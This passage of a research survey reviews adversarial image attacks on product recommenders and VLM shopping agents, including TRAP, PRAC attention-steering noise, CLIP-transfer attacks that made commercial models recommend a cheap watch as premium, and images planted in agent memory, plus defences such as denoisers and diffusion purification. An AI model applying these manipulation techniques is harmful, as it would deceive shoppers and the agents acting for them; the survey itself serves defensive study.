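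Neither study includes the pixel attack that did best without access to the users' taste vectors. That attack, by Cohen and colleagues, estimates gradients from the item's changing rank. Chen and colleagues reject it because a seller is unlikely to know a target user's full history, which is a fair objection to the version that targets single customers.

### How much of the gain comes from the adversarial signal?

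A generative attack adds an adversarial signal to a photo and also redraws the whole picture with an image generator, which could affect the product's rank even without the signal. Separating the two effects requires four versions of each photo. The table shows which of these versions the two studies measured under VBPR.

| Version of the photo | Ling and colleagues, Amazon Men (HR@5) | Chen and colleagues, Amazon Beauty (ER@5) |
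|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Not in the main table | 0.0095 |
| With pixel noise | 0.0002 (EXPA), 0.0012 (INSA) | 0.0091 |
| Redrawn, no signal | 0.0082 | Shown only in a chart |
| Redrawn, with signal | 0.0205 | 0.0149 |

With the signal switched off, AUV-Fusion still put the average item into the top five for about 280 users, more than three times as many as SPAF and seven times as many as INSA. On these numbers, just running the photo through the diffusion model would have beaten every rival attack in the study.

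Without a figure for the unaltered photos, we can't tell whether redrawing raised the items' rank. It may have done so, or the items may already have had a hit rate near 0.0082, in which case redrawing made no difference and EXPA, INSA and SPAF all lowered their rank. Liu and Larson's test favours the first explanation, since the unaltered photos there had a hit rate of 0.0017 under VBPR on the same dataset. But that test used 1,000 random items without interactions, while Ling and colleagues used the ten items with the fewest interactions. With only ten items, the average would be about 0.008 if one had a hit rate of 0.08 and the rest had almost none.

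The signal itself clearly helps, since it raised the hit rate from 0.0082 to 0.0205. Ling and colleagues also tested a perturbation trained without the alignment loss, the part that pulls the photo towards customers' tastes. It scored 0.0108. The difference from no signal is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, so there is little sign that a perturbation helps unless it is trained to match customers' tastes. Restoring the alignment loss added about 330 users per item.

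The standard deviations are puzzling, however. The standard deviation is 0.00002, or less than one user, for the full attack and 0.0032, or about 110 users, with the signal off. Both versions start by adding random noise to the photo's latent code, so one would expect both to vary. Ling and colleagues take the small figure as evidence that the signal makes the attack more stable. The repeated runs could also have reused the same starting noise or finished photos, in which case a seller who started from different noise might get a different result.

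In IPDGI, photos redrawn without a perturbation sometimes rank higher than photos redrawn with one based on a badly chosen reference item. Unless this is variation between runs, it suggests that some of the perturbation survives the denoising, because a perturbation that the diffusion model had removed couldn't lower the rank.

### Do ranking models favour generated images?

Redrawn photos might rank higher because some ranking models favour AI-generated images in general. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested for this bias in models that search for images matching a text, following an earlier finding that text search favours passages written by language models.

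Xu and colleagues used Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two sets of photos in which each photo has five human-written captions. For every photo, GPT-3.5 merged the captions into one description, and Stable Diffusion generated several images from it. The researchers kept the image most similar to the photo, as measured by a CLIP model. They then mixed equal numbers of photos and generated images and searched the mix using the original captions as queries.

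This comparison is fair only if the generated pictures don't match the captions better than the photos do. Five people checked this, and on Flickr30k they found the photo more relevant in 46% of cases, the generated picture in 14%, and the two equally relevant in 40%. The results for MSCOCO were similar, so if anything, the photos should have ranked higher.

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model put the matching photo or the matching generated picture in first place.

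| Search model | Flickr30k: photo | Flickr30k: generated | MSCOCO: photo | MSCOCO: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |

The bias towards generated pictures is very large in FLAVA, moderate in most of the other models and almost absent in BEIT-3, at least for first place, so one can't assume that a given recommender favours them.

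Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause of the bias. They retrained VSE so that generated pictures no longer scored higher than real photos, and found that this had shifted the feature vectors of very different pictures in roughly the same direction. They then added the reverse of this shift to the original VSE's vectors for real photos. The photos' NDCG@1 had been about 10% lower than that of the generated pictures, and it was now 18% higher. So generated pictures seem to share a feature that people don't see and that raises their relevance scores. Training VSE on a mixture of real photos and generated pictures made the bias stronger, and the bias grew with the share of generated pictures.

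Something similar could happen in a recommender. If redrawing shifts every photo's features in the same direction, VBPR's visual terms could move every redrawn photo up the ranking, or just as easily down. The search models compare a picture with a text, whereas VBPR compares it with what customers have bought. Xu and colleagues' pictures were also generated from scratch from a description, while AUV-Fusion starts from the product photo and keeps much of it.

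Another, more ordinary explanation is that a diffusion model tends to smooth out grain and uneven backgrounds, so a redrawn amateur photo may look more like the professional photos of popular products.

One could test these explanations by redrawing several hundred product photos without any signal and comparing their ranks with those of the originals. If the redrawn photos rise, one could compute the average shift in their features and add it to the feature vectors of other, unaltered photos. If those items also rise, the recommender is ranking items higher because of a trace common to the generator's images. The test should also include photos cleaned with ordinary noise-reduction software, to rule out simple tidying as the cause.

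A recommender that favours redrawn photos would matter even without attacks, because honest sellers who retouch their pictures with an image generator would gain an unearned advantage over those who upload unedited photos.

### Computing cost, the extractor and compression

The published figures allow only a rough comparison of how much computation the attacks need. INSA took about seven seconds per photo, while SPAF needs 18 hours of decoder training before its first photo. For the other attacks, the amount can only be estimated from the settings. EXPA sends a photo through the extractor 5,000 times, while IPDGI needs 30 such rounds plus 15 denoising steps, so IPDGI may well need less computation. AUV-Fusion trains for 100 epochs with 50 denoising steps each, which comes to about 5,000 passes through a diffusion model for a single photo if every epoch runs all the steps.

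IPDGI needs the extractor as much as EXPA does. Ling and colleagues tested SPAF and AUV-Fusion without it, and both beat the pixel attacks under DVBPR. But hit rates were so low that SPAF's lead over INSA, the closest pixel attack, was 11 users per item on Amazon Men.

Platforms usually resize and compress the photos they receive, which might weaken either kind of attack. Liu and Larson saved 100 attacked photos as JPEG files of decreasing quality and, separately, reduced the number of brightness levels. EXPA's effect disappeared at some settings, while INSA's mostly survived, even when compression destroyed much of the picture. They didn't test resizing. Chen and colleagues and Ling and colleagues report neither the JPEG test nor the brightness test for their generated photos. Nobody has measured on a recommender whether a change in texture survives compression better than faint noise, though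 one might expect it to.

### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would attack the same items with both methods and give both attackers the same knowledge. Both could have access to the exact feature extractor in one round and only to a stand-in network in another. Each round should use a pixel attack designed for those conditions, with a sensible reference item and enough time to optimise.

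A fair comparison also requires the attacks to be equally visible. IPDGI's photos looked better than the pixel attack's and still gained more exposure. This could be a real advantage of the generator, but it's hard to tell with such a weak baseline. One could adjust each attack's strength until people notice tampering equally often, instead of fixing a limit in brightness levels, and then compare the hit rates.

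Every item would appear in four versions: the original photo, the photo with pixel noise, the photo redrawn without a signal, and the photo redrawn with one. Comparing the difference between the two redrawn versions with the difference between the noisy photo and the original would measure the generator's benefit as a carrier for the signal. Only one photo should change at a time, so that attacked items don't compete with each other. Each generative attack should run several times with fresh noise.

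Most of the material for this test is public, including the code from Liu and Larson and from Lin and colleagues. The studies with generators used six, ten or 112 target items, but the test would need far more; Liu and Larson used 1,000.

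## Do these attacks work on vision-language models that compare and buy products?

The attacks described so far target recommenders that have learned customers' tastes. A shopper can also leave the choice to a vision-language model (VLM), which processes the same photos from the same sellers. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes a VLM that already ranks products in Taobao's image search, where it raised the value of sales in one part of the app by about 10%. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) points to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft that operate a computer for their users and can make purchasing decisions.

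### A different kind of ranker

A shopping agent typically works from screenshots. When a user asks for a black T-shirt, the agent searches a shop and the VLM picks a product from the results page. In the studies below, the VLM has no stored taste vector for Ana or Ben, so its choice depends on the request, the page and any general preferences it acquired in training. A photo that sways the model may therefore work for everyone who makes a similar request.

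VBPR scores each item separately, so a competitor's photo can't change an item's score. A VLM processes all the candidates together, so its choice can depend on the products next to the target or on the target's position. Kimi-VL, one of the models Seip and Hein tested, favours the product in the first position. A VLM also reads the titles, prices and ratings beside the photos.

These studies measure the selection rate, the share of trials in which the model chooses the target item. With five products on the page, a model choosing at random would pick the target 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% among a thousand items. The tests also start with the target already on the page. In a real shop, the site's search or recommender decides which products appear there, so a seller might need one photo that works on two very different systems.

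### TRAP: pushing a photo towards "premium quality"

*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) presents the main generative attack on such models. The attacker can alter one image, see the competing images and query the model, but can't read its parameters. The attack moves the image towards a flattering concept such as "luxury" or "premium quality". This should help if the model prefers images whose features lie close to a description of what the user wants.

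To measure closeness, TRAP compares the photo's CLIP vector with that of a flattering phrase. It starts from the photo's vector $e_0$ and adjusts a copy, $e$, by gradient descent to reduce

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lambda_2\left[1 - \cos(e, e_{\text{text}})\right] + \lambda_3\left\lVert d(e) - d(e_0)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $x'$ is the picture that Stable Diffusion produces from $e$, and $e_{\text{text}}$ is the vector of the flattering phrase. The first term keeps the picture similar to the original, and the second moves its vector towards $e_{\text{text}}$. The third term uses a small network that splits the vector into a part that fits the phrase and a distinctive part $d$, which should hold details such as colour and shape. Kang, Yeon and Singh warn that without this term, pictures of different apples could all become generic red blobs.

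Stable Diffusion produces the picture by adding some noise to the original photo and then denoising it, guided by the part of the vector that fits the phrase instead of an ordinary prompt. After every 20 gradient steps, TRAP tests the result in 100 trials and counts how often the model chooses it. It also searches for the edit strength and classifier-free guidance scale that work best. The attack stops when the model chooses the image at least as often as chance would predict, or after 20 rounds.

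A spatial mask is meant to concentrate the changes on the product. A second network draws the mask and a segmentation model refines it, but the published formula uses only the mask's average and multiplies the whole vector by that number. If the average is 0.4, every entry of the vector shrinks to 40% of its size. This can weaken the prompt, but it can't protect the background because Stable Diffusion receives no information about where the product is.

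### What TRAP's 100% means

Kang, Yeon and Singh tested TRAP on 100 captioned everyday photos from the COCO dataset. They report a 100% success rate on the open models LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B. A pixel attack that estimates gradients from queries reached 22% to 36%, and Stable Diffusion without the optimisation reached 18% to 24%.

TRAP counts an attack as successful if the model picks the altered image from a set of four in more than a quarter of the trials, which is chance level, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean that the models always chose it. An image as attractive as its competitors would pass that test about 45% of the time by luck. With five independent attempts, it would pass at least once in about 95% of cases, and TRAP may take up to 20. The paper doesn't make clear whether the final score comes from fresh trials. However, a chart shows that success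 stays high when the threshold is raised, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The starting pictures were also unusually poor, because the experimenters first degraded each photo with a negative prompt and checked that the model chose it less often than chance. Part of TRAP's gain may therefore come from undoing that damage, which is less useful to a seller who already has a decent photo. The paper calls the edits imperceptible to humans but reports no test with people.

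### PRAC: drawing the model's attention with faint noise

Seip and Hein's attack, PRAC, adds pixel noise that draws the model's attention to the target product, and it needs no image generator. A VLM divides a screenshot into small squares and turns each into a token, a vector that it processes much like a word. As the model writes its answer, units called attention heads give every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next word.

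Let $\Psi_h(t,P)$ be the total weight that head $h$ gives to the product's tokens when the model writes word $t$, and $\Psi_h(t,V)$ the weight it gives to the whole screenshot. PRAC increases the average, over words and heads, of

$$\log \frac{\Psi_h(t,P)}{\Psi_h(t,V)}$$

The logarithm favours noise that affects many heads. Suppose two heads give the product 90% and 10% of their visual attention. Their ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. Two heads at 50% each would give 50% by either method. The attack includes only the heads that draw noticeably on the image and the words that depend most on the image.

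Seip and Hein target attention because the desired answer isn't fixed. An agent may answer with click coordinates, which depend on where the product appears on the page, and the seller doesn't know that in advance. To keep the noise from depending on one layout, they optimise it for all five positions at once and keep replacing the competing products. The noise changes each colour value by at most about 8 levels out of 255, a quarter of Liu and Larson's main limit. But the attacker needs full access to the agent's model or to the open model it is based on.

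A model could attend closely to a shirt and still reject it. To link attention to approval, PRAC has the model recommend a product, replaces that product's name with the target's, and lets the model continue the text. The noise then draws attention to the target while the model writes that recommendation.

### The two attacks in a web shop

The test shop shows five fashion products in a row, with names but no prices, and every product fits the request. The target's photo covers 6.7% of the screenshot. Seip and Hein tested 40 target products, each in all five positions and with varying competitors. The model's input also included the agent's earlier steps, starting from an empty browser. The table shows selection rates averaged over four open models and five system prompts.

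| Target's photo | What the attacker uses | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 20.7% |
| PRAC | The model's gradients | 83.7% |
| Pixel noise that makes a chosen recommendation more likely | The model's gradients | 61.1% |
| Visible words "Choose this product" | A text editor | 35.5% |
| Pixel noise computed on CLIP | Public CLIP models and the model's captions | 19.7% |
| TRAP | CLIP, Stable Diffusion and the model's choices | 17.6% |

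Compared with the unaltered photo, PRAC made the agents choose the target about four times as often, while TRAP made them choose it slightly less often.

TRAP's earlier 100% is the share of altered images that were chosen more often than chance, whereas the 17.6% is the share of choices that went to an altered image. If every altered image won 30% of four-way trials, where chance is 25%, the first measure would be 100% and the second 30%.

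The original test was also easier. According to Seip and Hein, a diffusion model generated TRAP's competitors from a shared description, and the VLM saw all four pictures in one strip and answered with a letter. Because the pictures showed much the same thing, a slight push towards "premium" could decide the choice. In the shop, TRAP's picture competed with real photos of different products. Seip and Hein found that it often looked unnatural, which they say is why the agents avoided it.

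However, their version of TRAP may not show how well the attack can work. It used a learning rate ten times the one in the original paper, which could have made the images look stranger. It also chose its images in four-way trials, and an image that wins those may not win on a shop page.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator either, because PRAC had access to the model's gradients and TRAP didn't. The CLIP-based pixel attack also had no access to them and did no better than the unaltered photos.

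PRAC needs gradients, which limits what an outside seller can do with it. Noise computed on one open model worked almost as well on three of four related or fine-tuned models. On the fourth, the selection rate fell to between 35% and 58%, depending on the prompt. On two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano, the selection rate stayed within a few points of the rate for unaltered photos.

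PRAC was also weaker on a mock accommodation site, where eight listings showed prices and ratings. It raised the average selection rate from 11% to 51%, with individual models ranging from 26% (GLM-4.6V) to 89% (Qwen3-VL). The extra information may have weakened the attack, but the photos were also smaller and the attack had to work in more listing positions.

### Noise that transfers to commercial models

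*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows that noise computed only on public CLIP models can change the recommendations of leading commercial models. The noise makes a photo's CLIP features resemble those of something else. In one case, the researchers made the features of a $50 watch photo resemble those of a Rolex, then had models compare the watch with a $440 Casio G-Shock. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended the Casio before the change and the $50 watch after it.

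They also gave ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch". They had altered one of the pictures, which showed a watch made of candy, to resemble an Apple Watch. The agent recommended it as "more premium" than its competitors. The same method can harm a rival. When the researchers altered a photo of an Apple Watch to resemble a candy watch, most of the models switched to a Samsung watch.

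This is good evidence that the attack can work on commercial systems, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose the products by hand and give no success rate over a large set. Their closest measurement uses photos of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine in turn. Across the 90 pairings, four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. If the same is true of products, it would be easier to stop a model from recognizing a rival's product than to make one's own pass for a particular luxury brand.

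Printed text makes the attack harder because VLMs read it well. Photos of medicine boxes needed noise four times as strong, and the models often still mentioned the original name. A shampoo bottle with a large label may therefore be safer than a plain shoe. A long answer can also expose the attack. For example, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes but called them Air Jordans, the shoes the photo was altered to imitate. Zhang and colleagues concede that even weak noise can leave visible traces in high-resolution photos.

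CLIP-based noise had no effect in Seip and Hein's shop, but the two results are compatible. The shop attack targeted phrases such as "well-designed T-Shirt", a much smaller change of meaning than turning a cheap watch into a Rolex. It also had to work on 40 products shown as small pictures, rather than on a few chosen examples. The models were different too, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

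### The words beside the picture

A seller also writes the product's title and description. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that changes both the text and the photo. A language model rewrites the description repeatedly, based on which item the agent picks each time. It also proposes concepts for faint, CLIP-based noise to add to the photo or remove from it. Each page offered eight items, so an agent choosing at random would pick the target 12.5% of the time.

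| Model choosing a shop product | Optimised text only | Optimised text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral-Large | 17% | 21% |

Most of the effect on the GPT models came from the text. Across these tests and a similar set with films, altering the image as well added an average of 3.5 percentage points. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a four-point difference in one row could easily be chance, although altering the image as well never lowered the rate.

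In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues left the text unchanged and altered the photos to more closely match popular search terms, such as "marble table". GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 6.5% to 25.3%. Those gains could be valuable to a seller, but they show far less control than PRAC achieved using the model's gradients.

An earlier method that fills the description with superlatives worked almost as well as the combined attack, reaching 70% on GPT-4.1, but it was easy to spot. The researchers told GPT-4.1 that one of eight listings was manipulated and asked it to find that listing. It found the one filled with superlatives 98% of the time and the one with optimised text and image 26% of the time.

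### Restyling the photo in plain sight

An image generator can also make a product look more attractive through visible changes. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked an image-editing model to keep the product the same but make the picture more appealing. They then refined the instructions in a loop that doesn't require gradients. A VLM compared two edited versions and explained its choice, a language model used the explanation to write new instructions, and the editing model produced the next version.

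The tests covered nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose between paired pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. A model's choice counted only if it stayed the same when the two pictures were swapped. Simply asking for a more appealing picture raised the probability of selection by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The better refinement methods often added another 10 to 30 points.

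The edits seem to have made the difference. For products, they included everyday settings, dramatic lighting, people using the product and views of its contents. Xu and colleagues found that some search models favour generated images, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because both pictures in each pair were generated. Cherep and colleagues had passed the original photos through the same editing model to enlarge them.

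People responded much as the VLMs did. In an experiment, 154 participants chose the original pictures about 30% of the time, the simply edited ones 56% to 62% and the refined ones 62% to 68%. The simple edit raised these rates by about as much as it did for the VLMs. But unlike a better photographer, the generator may invent what it shows. If the original photo shows a closed bag, a picture of its inside can't come from that photo. Cherep and colleagues checked that the edits preserved the product's identity, but they allowed changes to minor features and acknowledge that the line between changing how a product is presented and changing the product itself can be unclear.

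The researchers condensed the successful edits into general instructions, but on products these instructions did worse than the simple request for a more appealing picture. The researchers suggest that different kinds of products need different edits.

### Images planted in an agent's memory

Some proposed shopping agents would keep a long-term memory of a user's photos and requests. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that plants an altered lifestyle photo in this memory, so that the agent retrieves it months later and recommends the attacker's product. In Qian's tests, 85% of the final recommendations matched the attacker's goal.

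The evidence for this attack is thin. It comes from one author's simulated shop with scripted users, where a recommendation counts as a match if its text is similar enough to the goal. The memory system also used one of the CLIP models that the attack used to compute its noise. A stricter measure of success averaged 81% on the models used to compute the noise and 69% on models left out. The attacker must also get the photo into another user's stored memory, for instance through shared content, which is harder than uploading it to their own listing. Qian acknowledges that the attack still needs testing in real systems.

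### Does a plausible attack need a generator?

EXPA needed visible noise to have much effect under VBPR, but PRAC redirected most choices with noise of about 8 levels, and Zhang and colleagues changed several commercial models' recommendations with similarly weak noise. TRAP, the generative attack, produced the less natural pictures in Seip and Hein's comparison. The evidence shows that, for VLMs at least, an attacker doesn't need a generator to alter a photo subtly. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise conclude in their survey that attacks using diffusion models still lag behind on closed frontier models.

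It is unclear how plausible the pixel attacks look to shoppers. Seip and Hein argue that people would either miss the noise or take it for poor image quality, but they report no test with people. No generative attack has had the same access to a VLM's gradients as PRAC. A generative attack that optimised the latent code through the denoising steps, as AUV-Fusion does for recommenders, might do much better than TRAP.

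For a seller without that access, the generator's main advantage may be that its changes don't need to be hidden. Restyled photos influenced all nine models on average, as well as people, and an attractive setting doesn't look like tampering. The buyer is harmed only if the picture misrepresents the product, which the selection rates in these studies don't measure.

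## What defences work against altered item images?

A platform can train its ranker to react less to altered photos, clean or inspect each photo on upload, and set rules that make altering photos less profitable, but it can't stop sellers from altering them before upload. Nearly all published tests of these defences used pixel noise, so they are better evidence about attacks like EXPA than about IPDGI or AUV-Fusion.

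### Training the ranker on worst cases

AMR is VBPR with adversarial training. At each step of learning, it shifts the items' image features in the direction that most damages the ranking, then adjusts the ranker to cope with the damage. With $i$ an item that user $u$ took and $j$ one they didn't, the objective is

$$\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(u,i,j)} \left[ -\ln\sigma\left(p_{u,i}-p_{u,j}\right) - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \ln\sigma\left(p'_{u,i}-p'_{u,j}\right) \right] + \lambda_{\Theta}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

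where the scores $p'$ use the shifted features $f_i + \Delta_i$, and the shift is the worst one within a limit:

$$\Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \sum_{(u,i,j)} -\ln\sigma\left(p'_{u,i}-p'_{u,j}\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the ranker's parameters and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. The first term is the ordinary BPR loss, the second is the same loss under attack, and $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ sets the balance between them. (Liu and Larson write the shift as a change to the model's parameters instead of the features.)

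AMR's designers wanted better recommendations, and they got them. In Liu and Larson's test on Amazon Men, the HR@5 of users' own held-out purchases was 0.0289 under AMR and 0.0191 under VBPR. Protection against attacked photos was another matter. These are the hit rates of the cold items:

| HR@5 | Amazon Men, VBPR | Amazon Men, AMR | Tradesy, VBPR | Tradesy, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
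| INSA | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| EXPA | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
| c-SEMA | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |

The insider attack put the average item into the top-five lists of about 25,600 Amazon Men users under AMR, compared with 9,200 under VBPR. AMR stopped only c-SEMA, the attack that pastes jeans into the item's image, and only on Amazon Men.

A likely reason, given in *Denoise to Protect* (Merra, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), is that a small change to the pixels can move the features much further than the shifts AMR is trained on. In the example with Ana, training a ranker to tolerate shifts of 0.05 in a feature gives little protection against a photo that shifts it by 0.6. Training with larger shifts might help, but the platform would have to guess how strong an attack will be.

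### Compressing every photo

Compression takes less computation and doesn't require changing the ranker. JPEG discards fine detail, where much of the attack's noise is. Reducing the bit depth rounds colour values to a coarser scale. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart, so an original value of 100 and an attacked value of 104 both become 109.

In the compression test mentioned earlier, Liu and Larson tried five strengths of JPEG and six bit depths. They counted a defence as successful if the attacked items' HR@5 fell to that of unaltered cold items. Compression defeated INSA in one of the twelve combinations of ranker, dataset and type of compression, and EXPA in eight. Because a platform doesn't know which images are attacked, it would have to compress honest sellers' photos just as heavily, and the test doesn't measure how much that would worsen ordinary recommendations.

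### Filters that learn to remove the noise

A learned filter can be more selective. AiD, the Adversarial Image Denoiser of Merra and colleagues, is a neural network that estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts it from the photo. Its loss compares the cleaned photo with the original in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \varphi - \hat{\varphi} \rVert + \eta\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\left(s_{u,i}(\varphi) - s_{u,i}(\hat{\varphi})\right)^2$$

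The vectors $\varphi$ and $\hat{\varphi}$ hold the features of the original and the cleaned photo, and $s_{u,i}$ is the item's score in user $u$'s ranking. Training uses only the first term for 50 epochs ($\eta = 0$) and both terms for another 50 ($\eta = 1$). The extractor and the recommender stay fixed, so a platform could add AiD to an existing system.

Merra and colleagues attacked 200 items in each of three datasets, using INSA and a version of Cohen and colleagues' attack that requires full knowledge of the model. In each dataset, they trained AiD on 80% of these items and tested it on 10%, or 20 items. On Amazon Men, with a limit of 4 levels, INSA raised the average score by 2.22 without a defence and by 0.56 with AiD. The version of Cohen and colleagues' attack raised it by 2.24 without a defence and by 1.00 with AiD. AMR did not reduce the increase from either attack.

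Merra and colleagues also divided the relative change in the top-50 hit rate with the defence by the change without it, so 0 is ideal and 1 means no benefit. AiD scored 0.09 and 0.08 on Amazon Men but 1.12 and 3.33 on Pinterest data, where the hit rate changed more with the defence than without it. They explain that the attacks had little effect on the Pinterest data even without the defence.

AiD was tested on two attacks it had been trained on, neither designed to account for the filter. It was also trained only on attacked photos. Most uploads on a real platform are clean, and the study doesn't report recommendation accuracy separately for clean images, so it is unknown whether running AiD on them makes recommendations less accurate.

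Yin and colleagues did measure that trade-off in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. Their denoiser rebuilds every photo, clean or attacked. It trains on clean photos and on photos with FGSM and PGD noise, and its loss compares both pixels and intermediate ResNet50 features. At test time it can also shrink the result by a random amount of up to 12 pixels and pad it back to size, which disturbs noise that depends on exact positions.

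Their main attack is sabotage: it alters photos so that items people want fall below items they don't. HR@10 therefore measures accuracy here, with each user's held-out purchase competing against 100 random items. These are the results for VBPR on Amazon Men:

| Photos | No defence | AMR | Denoiser | Denoiser with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4261 | 0.4265 | 0.4260 | 0.4257 |
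| FGSM noise | 0.0286 | 0.0262 | 0.4103 | 0.4090 |
| PGD noise | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0892 | 0.2719 |

The denoiser barely reduced accuracy on clean photos and nearly reversed the effect of FGSM. Against PGD, it had to be combined with the random resizing, and the two together recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

The paper also reports results for DVBPR, but these shouldn't count as separate evidence. Apart from rounding, every DVBPR figure is the matching VBPR figure multiplied by 1.112, on both datasets and under every attack, which wouldn't happen if the two recommenders had been trained separately. The VBPR figures for clean Amazon Men photos are also inconsistent with each other. HR@5 is 0.3122 and a hit in the top five scores at least 0.387, so NDCG@5 can't be below 0.121, but the paper reports 0.1123.

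Against item-promotion attacks limited to 32 levels, the denoiser cut INSA's average rise in score from 7.13 to 0.32 and EXPA's from 8.03 to 0.30. These reductions are large, but Yin and colleagues don't report how many users saw the items. Oddly, without the denoiser, INSA raised the score less than EXPA did, even though INSA is designed to maximise it.

The second half of their system is a detector for attacked photos. A network turns the upload and its denoised copy into two vectors, and the platform flags the upload if the distance between them exceeds 0.2, because an unattacked photo should barely change when denoised. Training the detector jointly with the denoiser also improved the denoiser. Without joint training, the 0.2719 in the table fell to 0.1661.

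On the Amazon Men dataset, the detector classified 88% to 97% of photos correctly, depending on the strength of the noise. But about half of the test photos were attacked, and the share on a real platform would be far smaller. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were attacked and the detector were right 95% of the time on both attacked and clean photos, it would catch 95 of the attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

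In *Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model, rather than a purpose-built denoiser, to purify every uploaded image and detect adversarial ones. They study federated recommenders, in which users' devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Earlier attacks sent corrupted updates from fake users. Adding product images to the recommender made those attacks less effective, but it also let a seller attack the system by gradually changing an uploaded photo while the model trains. Combining the two kinds of attack was more dangerous than using either alone.

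### Diffusion purifiers on shop pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most thorough test of purification, carried out on shopping agents. The researchers built shop pages with five products, each with a photo, a price and a rating. An agent based on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose the product the user asked for. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it instead.

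The study uses imperceptible noise, which changes each colour value by up to 8 levels, and perceptible noise, which changes it by up to 64, twice Liu and Larson's limit. Two people could still identify the products in the more heavily altered photos. The experimenters also hardened some of the noise by optimising it to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, blur and added noise.

Smooth patterns of noise that had not been hardened fooled the agent on 41 of 60 pages. After the photos were halved in size, saved as JPEG and enlarged again, as a website might do, the same patterns worked on only 2 pages, while hardened noise still worked on 31.

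The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions that the agent's model responds to most. The table shows how often the agent still chose the right product at the perceptible tier, counting only the most successful attack on each page. Aware attackers know the defence and optimise their own noise through it.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
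|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Purification clearly works better than JPEG or random noise, with similar drawbacks, when the attacker doesn't know about it. On a further 273 pages, the four-step purifier kept 83.2% of choices correct, while JPEG, random noise and reduced bit depth kept at most 44.0%. The gap was similar with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One pass over a page took about a second on a high-end graphics card, compared with 46 seconds for the original 200-step version.

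The last column gives upper limits, since a longer attack could lower accuracy further. On a subset of 20 pages, tripling the length of the attack and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 15 points for uniform purification, but by only 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. However, this attacker optimises the noise for one exact page, including the competitors' photos, and a seller rarely knows what will appear beside the product.

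Lin and colleagues tested the imperceptible tier mainly on photographs containing text that the model had to read. Accuracy on these photographs was 87.6% with purification and 22.8% without a defence. JPEG compression at quality 20 gave 66.9%, which fell to 57.1% when the attacker made the noise robust to stronger compression. Against PRAC's faint noise on product photos, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate on one model from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the noise through JPEG compression raised it back to 53.3%.

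How a platform applies the purifier also affects accuracy. Many purifiers first shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, because the diffusion model works at that size. On photographs with text, this lowered accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. In a shop's images, small print, such as the text on a shampoo bottle, is most at risk. Processing the full-size image in overlapping tiles and taking a vote over 20 passes reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

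### What a purifier leaves in place

Natural photos make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrangements. Purification assumes that an adversarial change pushes a photo out of that part, as noise computed from gradients usually does, and uses denoising to bring it back. A generative attack aims to produce a photo that is already natural, so denoising may have little to correct.

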